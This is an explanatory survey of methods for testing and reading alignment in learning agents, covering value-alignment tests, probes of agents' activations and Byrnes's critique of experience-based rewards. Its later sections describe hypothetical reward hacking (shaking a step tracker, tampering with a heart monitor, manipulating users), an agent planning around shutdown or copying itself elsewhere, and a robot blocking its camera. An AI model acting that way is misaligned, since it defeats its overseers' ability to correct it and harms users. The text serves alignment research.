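Take any state, an action a that is best for the person, and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) list the discounted amount of each feature that follows from each action if the person's best policy takes over afterwards. If w′ is the robot's list of weights, it passes this item when

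w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

A robot that passes every such item is exactly aligned, and many of the items are redundant.

One of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds is an island where the person's reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square of water. Suppose a dry route to the goal crosses four white squares, while a wet route crosses one white and one blue. Without discounting, the robot passes this test item if three times its weight for white is greater than its weight for blue. A robot with weights of −1 for white and −10 for blue passes, since −3 is greater than −10, even though its penalty for water is much smaller than the person's. A robot with weights of −1 and −2 fails because it would take the wet route. The inequality has to be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would value both routes equally and might take either.

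The tester doesn't have to see the weights. On the island, she only needs to ask whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. She can also calculate the reward for a move from an agent's values, as Q(s, a) − γV(s′) averaged over the possible next states, but only if the agent has finished learning. In the corridor, the settled values give 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the move from cell 2 to cell 3, which is correct. After only two episodes, the same calculation gives 0.225 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.45, as if someone had penalised the move.

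The CoinRun agent violates the assumption in another way. A tester who queried its critic would get a consistent ranking, but its actor didn't follow that ranking.

If the tester can only watch the robot act, she can't verify exact alignment. A robot that steps into the water one time in a hundred will give the right answer to a single query 99% of the time. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several ways of choosing which states to ask about. In random gridworlds, tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes, as the theory predicts. The most accurate test that used only actions checked the robot's move at each step along a few informative routes, and was nearly perfect. Testing every state where the best action was much better than average took many more queries, because many of those states tested the same thing.

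They also dropped the assumption that the person can write down her reward function. In a driving simulator, a program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of short drives, then built a test from her answers. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of these used only six of the 100 questions the program had asked her. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. It isn't clear from the pilot how much of the drop came from inconsistent answers and how much from features that didn't capture what people cared about.

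If a robot is assumed to be rational, and a tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it, two environments are enough to establish ε-value alignment in every world with the same states and reward function, even if actions have different effects. Rationality lets the tester infer from a few choices what the robot will do everywhere else. She couldn't make that inference about an agent that has learned separate habits for separate situations. The result also applies only to the robot as it was when tested, and further training could undo the alignment.

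### Does the agent know what a person wants?

An agent might also hold useful information about people's preferences without acting on those preferences. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, looked for this in a gridworld where an agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can press another button to turn on an electric fence, which scares the human away but reduces the agent's reward for every step it stays on. The best plan is to turn on the fence just before the human loses patience.

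Wichers trained DQN agents on this task, then used 50 labelled examples to train a small network to predict from the agent's activations whether the human was content. Activations are the numbers that the units in a neural network produce as it runs. For comparison, Wichers trained other predictors on other inputs. The scores are AUCs, like those of the success detectors, and 0.5 is chance.

| Input to the predictor | AUC |
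|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| A picture of the board | 0.80 |
| The agent's Q-values | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples | 0.79 |

The last row's agent had a reward that didn't depend on the human's mood, and its activations were hardly more useful than a picture of its board, which scored 0.78. So the other agent probably tracked the mood because its reward depended on it. The Q-values did much worse than the activations, so information about the human was easier to find in the agent's internal processing than in its ranking of actions.

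This agent was learning when to use an electric fence on somebody. It needed to predict what the human wanted, but nothing in its training encouraged it to pursue the same goal. Wichers suggests training the agent with the predictor as its new reward function, then repeating the process. The experiment didn't include this step, so it doesn't show whether the predictor would stay accurate once an agent began to optimise for it.

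In *Extraction of human preferences* (2021), Wichers and three colleagues tried to extend the result. They added new layers to the agent's network, compressed its activations, and searched for a smaller network inside it that already predicted the preference. In the apple gridworld, it again worked better to build on the agent's network than to start from images of the board.

They then tried the shooting game Doom, where the simulated human appeared as a monster and the "preference" was whether the monster was attacking the agent or a marine. With 50 examples, the methods that used the agent's network did no better than a network trained on the screen. The team concluded that the approach didn't look promising and stopped.

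The negative result has more than one explanation. A reader of the post pointed out that some preferences are easy to read from the screen and others are too hard for the agent to learn, so the method can help only with those in between. Mislav Jurić, a member of the team, agreed and said they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition. The Doom agent may have had accurate information about whom the monster was attacking, but if the screen showed this just as plainly, that information would have given the predictor no advantage.

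### Reading success from a robot's activations

Researchers can use similar methods to look for an estimate of success itself. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations, so it never has to predict reward. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models carry information about success anyway. They froze the models' weights and trained a linear probe on the models' activations. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs.

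In a successful attempt, the quantity was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, so it was 1 on the last step and about 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. It was always 0 in a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues used 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts at simulated tasks. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the best result for each kind of input.

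| Input to the probe | R² on new attempts at familiar tasks | R² on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a VLA | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, another VLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general model of images and text | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's sense of its own position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |
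| Which task it is | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A probe could in principle do well by tracking elapsed time or recognising easy tasks. The bottom two rows suggest that neither would help much, and Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter check. They paired frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.2, so neither cue could distinguish the frames. A probe on Pi0.5 ranked the better frame higher in 94.22% of 4,605 pairs. The average over ten versions of the probe was 92.16%, and accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

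These controls are good evidence that the activations separate promising situations from unpromising ones, but weaker evidence that the robot has its own notion of success, because DINOv2 and CLIP, general-purpose models with no part in controlling the robot, did almost as well as the VLAs. The picture shows when a plate is nearly in place, so any good summary of the picture will include that information.

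Results were weaker when the instruction changed but the image stayed the same. A probe on Pi0.5 scored the situation higher under the original instruction in only 53.7% of pairs, ranging from 91% for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 9% for opening the top drawer. The score responded to the instruction, but often in the wrong direction, so it can't measure success at whatever task the robot is given. On RobotWin, another set of tasks, R² fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to −0.85 on unfamiliar ones, much worse than always predicting the average.

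Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to help choose the robot's actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 possible movements, and a simulator played out the first five actions of each. Success at pushing a plate rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when the robot picked a proposal at random and 26.7% when it acted normally. Success on the wine-rack task was about 8 percentage points higher than with either alternative, but success at opening the middle drawer hardly improved.

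But the selector also used results from the simulator. If any proposal succeeded there, the selector considered only the successful ones. Otherwise it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Neither comparison had access to the simulator's results, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much the probe contributed. Even if the whole gain came from the probe, this would show only that an outside program can use the information, not that the robot's policy does. Zhang and colleagues think the policy leaves much of it unused.

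To find out whether a policy uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the action changes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a linear probe to test whether a hidden state of the task can be read from an agent's activations. It then tests separately whether the agent uses that state, by editing the activations in the direction that represents it and comparing the effect on the agent's action with that of a random edit of the same size.

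An agent can represent how good its actions are without choosing actions accordingly. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studied agents built on language models, including some that navigated a grid. It ranked the possible moves by how far each would leave the agent from its goal on the agent's partial map, then looked for this ranking in the model's hidden states. The paper reports that a linear probe could read the values of actions but that these values didn't determine what the agents did. Probe scores are therefore not enough reason to trust such an agent, because it doesn't reliably act on the values the probe reads.

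### Rewards drawn from experience

All these tests examine an agent at one moment. Trust is hardest to establish for an agent that keeps learning for years, and Silver and Sutton expect the most capable agents to learn this way (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025).

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings limit the agents trained on them. If an expert scores a recipe by reading it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. These include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, and people's reports of what happened to them, such as whether a cake tasted good.

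A single grounded signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's request. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is. They call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the upper goal and grounded signals as the lower one. It resembles the search for optimal rewards by Singh and colleagues, with user feedback in place of the fitness function.

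For the proposal to work, some combination of the available signals must still reward what the user wants when a very capable agent tries to maximize it. The feedback must also lead to that combination before the agent does serious harm. The proposal would look weaker if agents learned to get better feedback without helping the user, or if every correction led them to a new exploit. Silver and Sutton sketch the proposal but report no experiment that tests either condition. Silver has said in a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research.

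Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the plan leaves the agent with a flawed reward and a critic nobody can predict.

Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded according to step count could raise the count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is w times the number of steps, and that walking adds 10,000 steps a day while the shaker adds 50,000. If w is positive, the shaker earns more reward than walking. If w is negative, the agent does best to leave the tracker in a drawer. User feedback can change w, but no value of w makes walking the best option. Byrnes thinks the same is true of much larger sets of signals, and compares choosing among a hundred of them to moving around in a snake pit.

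Adding another signal to the reward could help. Suppose walking also lowers the user's resting heart rate by one beat per minute, and the reward is 1 for every 10,000 steps plus u for each beat per minute the heart rate drops. Walking then earns 1 + u and the shaker earns 5, so walking earns more if u is above 4. Silver and Sutton would presumably see this as the system working as intended. Byrnes would point out that the agent now has a reason to tamper with the heart monitor too. If the user's own feedback becomes the reward, the agent has a reason to pressure or manipulate the user. This is the same problem as riggable learning, but with much more capable agents.

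The second fault would remain even if the reward were perfect. As in his work on reward design, Byrnes worries that a planning agent relies on its critic, which is least reliable for inventive plans. He also worries that correction afterwards may come too late, for instance if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer. He accepts that errors in the critic could happen to cancel out errors in the reward, but sees no reason to expect it.

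Byrnes also explains why the trouble might not show up early. Developers usually train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He expects this to keep working until an agent can foresee that its developers will switch it off or edit it, and plans around them. Armstrong's block-pushing robot, which blocked its camera only when it planned far enough ahead, is a tiny example. But Armstrong built that world to produce this result, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it would arise.

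Byrnes's conclusion depends on agents becoming this good at planning while nobody knows of a reward function that would make them care about people. One way to prove him wrong would be to write such a function in code and have it withstand determined attempts to exploit it, and he invites Silver and Sutton to try. In the comments, he also agrees that there would be reason for optimism if an agent could seize control of its own reward but chose not to. Good behaviour from less capable agents would be only weak evidence against his view, because he predicts that too. This makes his view hard to test safely.

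One commenter thought that developers might have to fix reward hacking to make progress, because agents that kept producing papers and code that only looked good would never become very capable. Byrnes answered that a person could press a reward button only after confirming that a job had worked, for example once the money was in the bank. He argued that an agent able to learn from such rare rewards could be very profitable and still want nothing except the button. He conceded that this wouldn't produce trustworthy research on AI alignment, where wrong answers can convince people. The two ended up disagreeing about how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. Evidence that advanced agents stop improving until someone fixes their reward hacking would support the commenter's view.

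### The case for each kind of label

The best argument for fixed labels is that people can examine them before any agent acts on them. A 2024 dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, describes work that found major flaws in existing hand-written rewards for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks for such rewards. Nobody can check a reward model's weights in this way. Fixed labels also apply the same rule to every agent on every day, so a change in score must come from the agent or its circumstances.

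Inspecting a hand-specified success rule doesn't reveal what the agent has learned to pursue, as the CoinRun results show. Mistakes in a stable rule also persist until someone notices them. Inspection is most useful when designers can also calculate the best policy, as in Hungry-Thirsty.

Learned labels can cover cases that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gave a reason for inferring goals from people's comparisons between two behaviours: a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a slightly wrong goal, can lead to dangerous behaviour. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't define. The caregiver's agent benefited similarly on grids the caregiver had never seen.

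However, nobody has checked the labels for these extra cases. A reward model gives a number for an unfamiliar state even if it has learned nothing relevant, and an agent that maximises this number will seek out states where the number is too high. Nobody can detect this error from the model's output alone, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's undertrained reward model showed, so someone has to keep comparing the agent's results with the task criterion.
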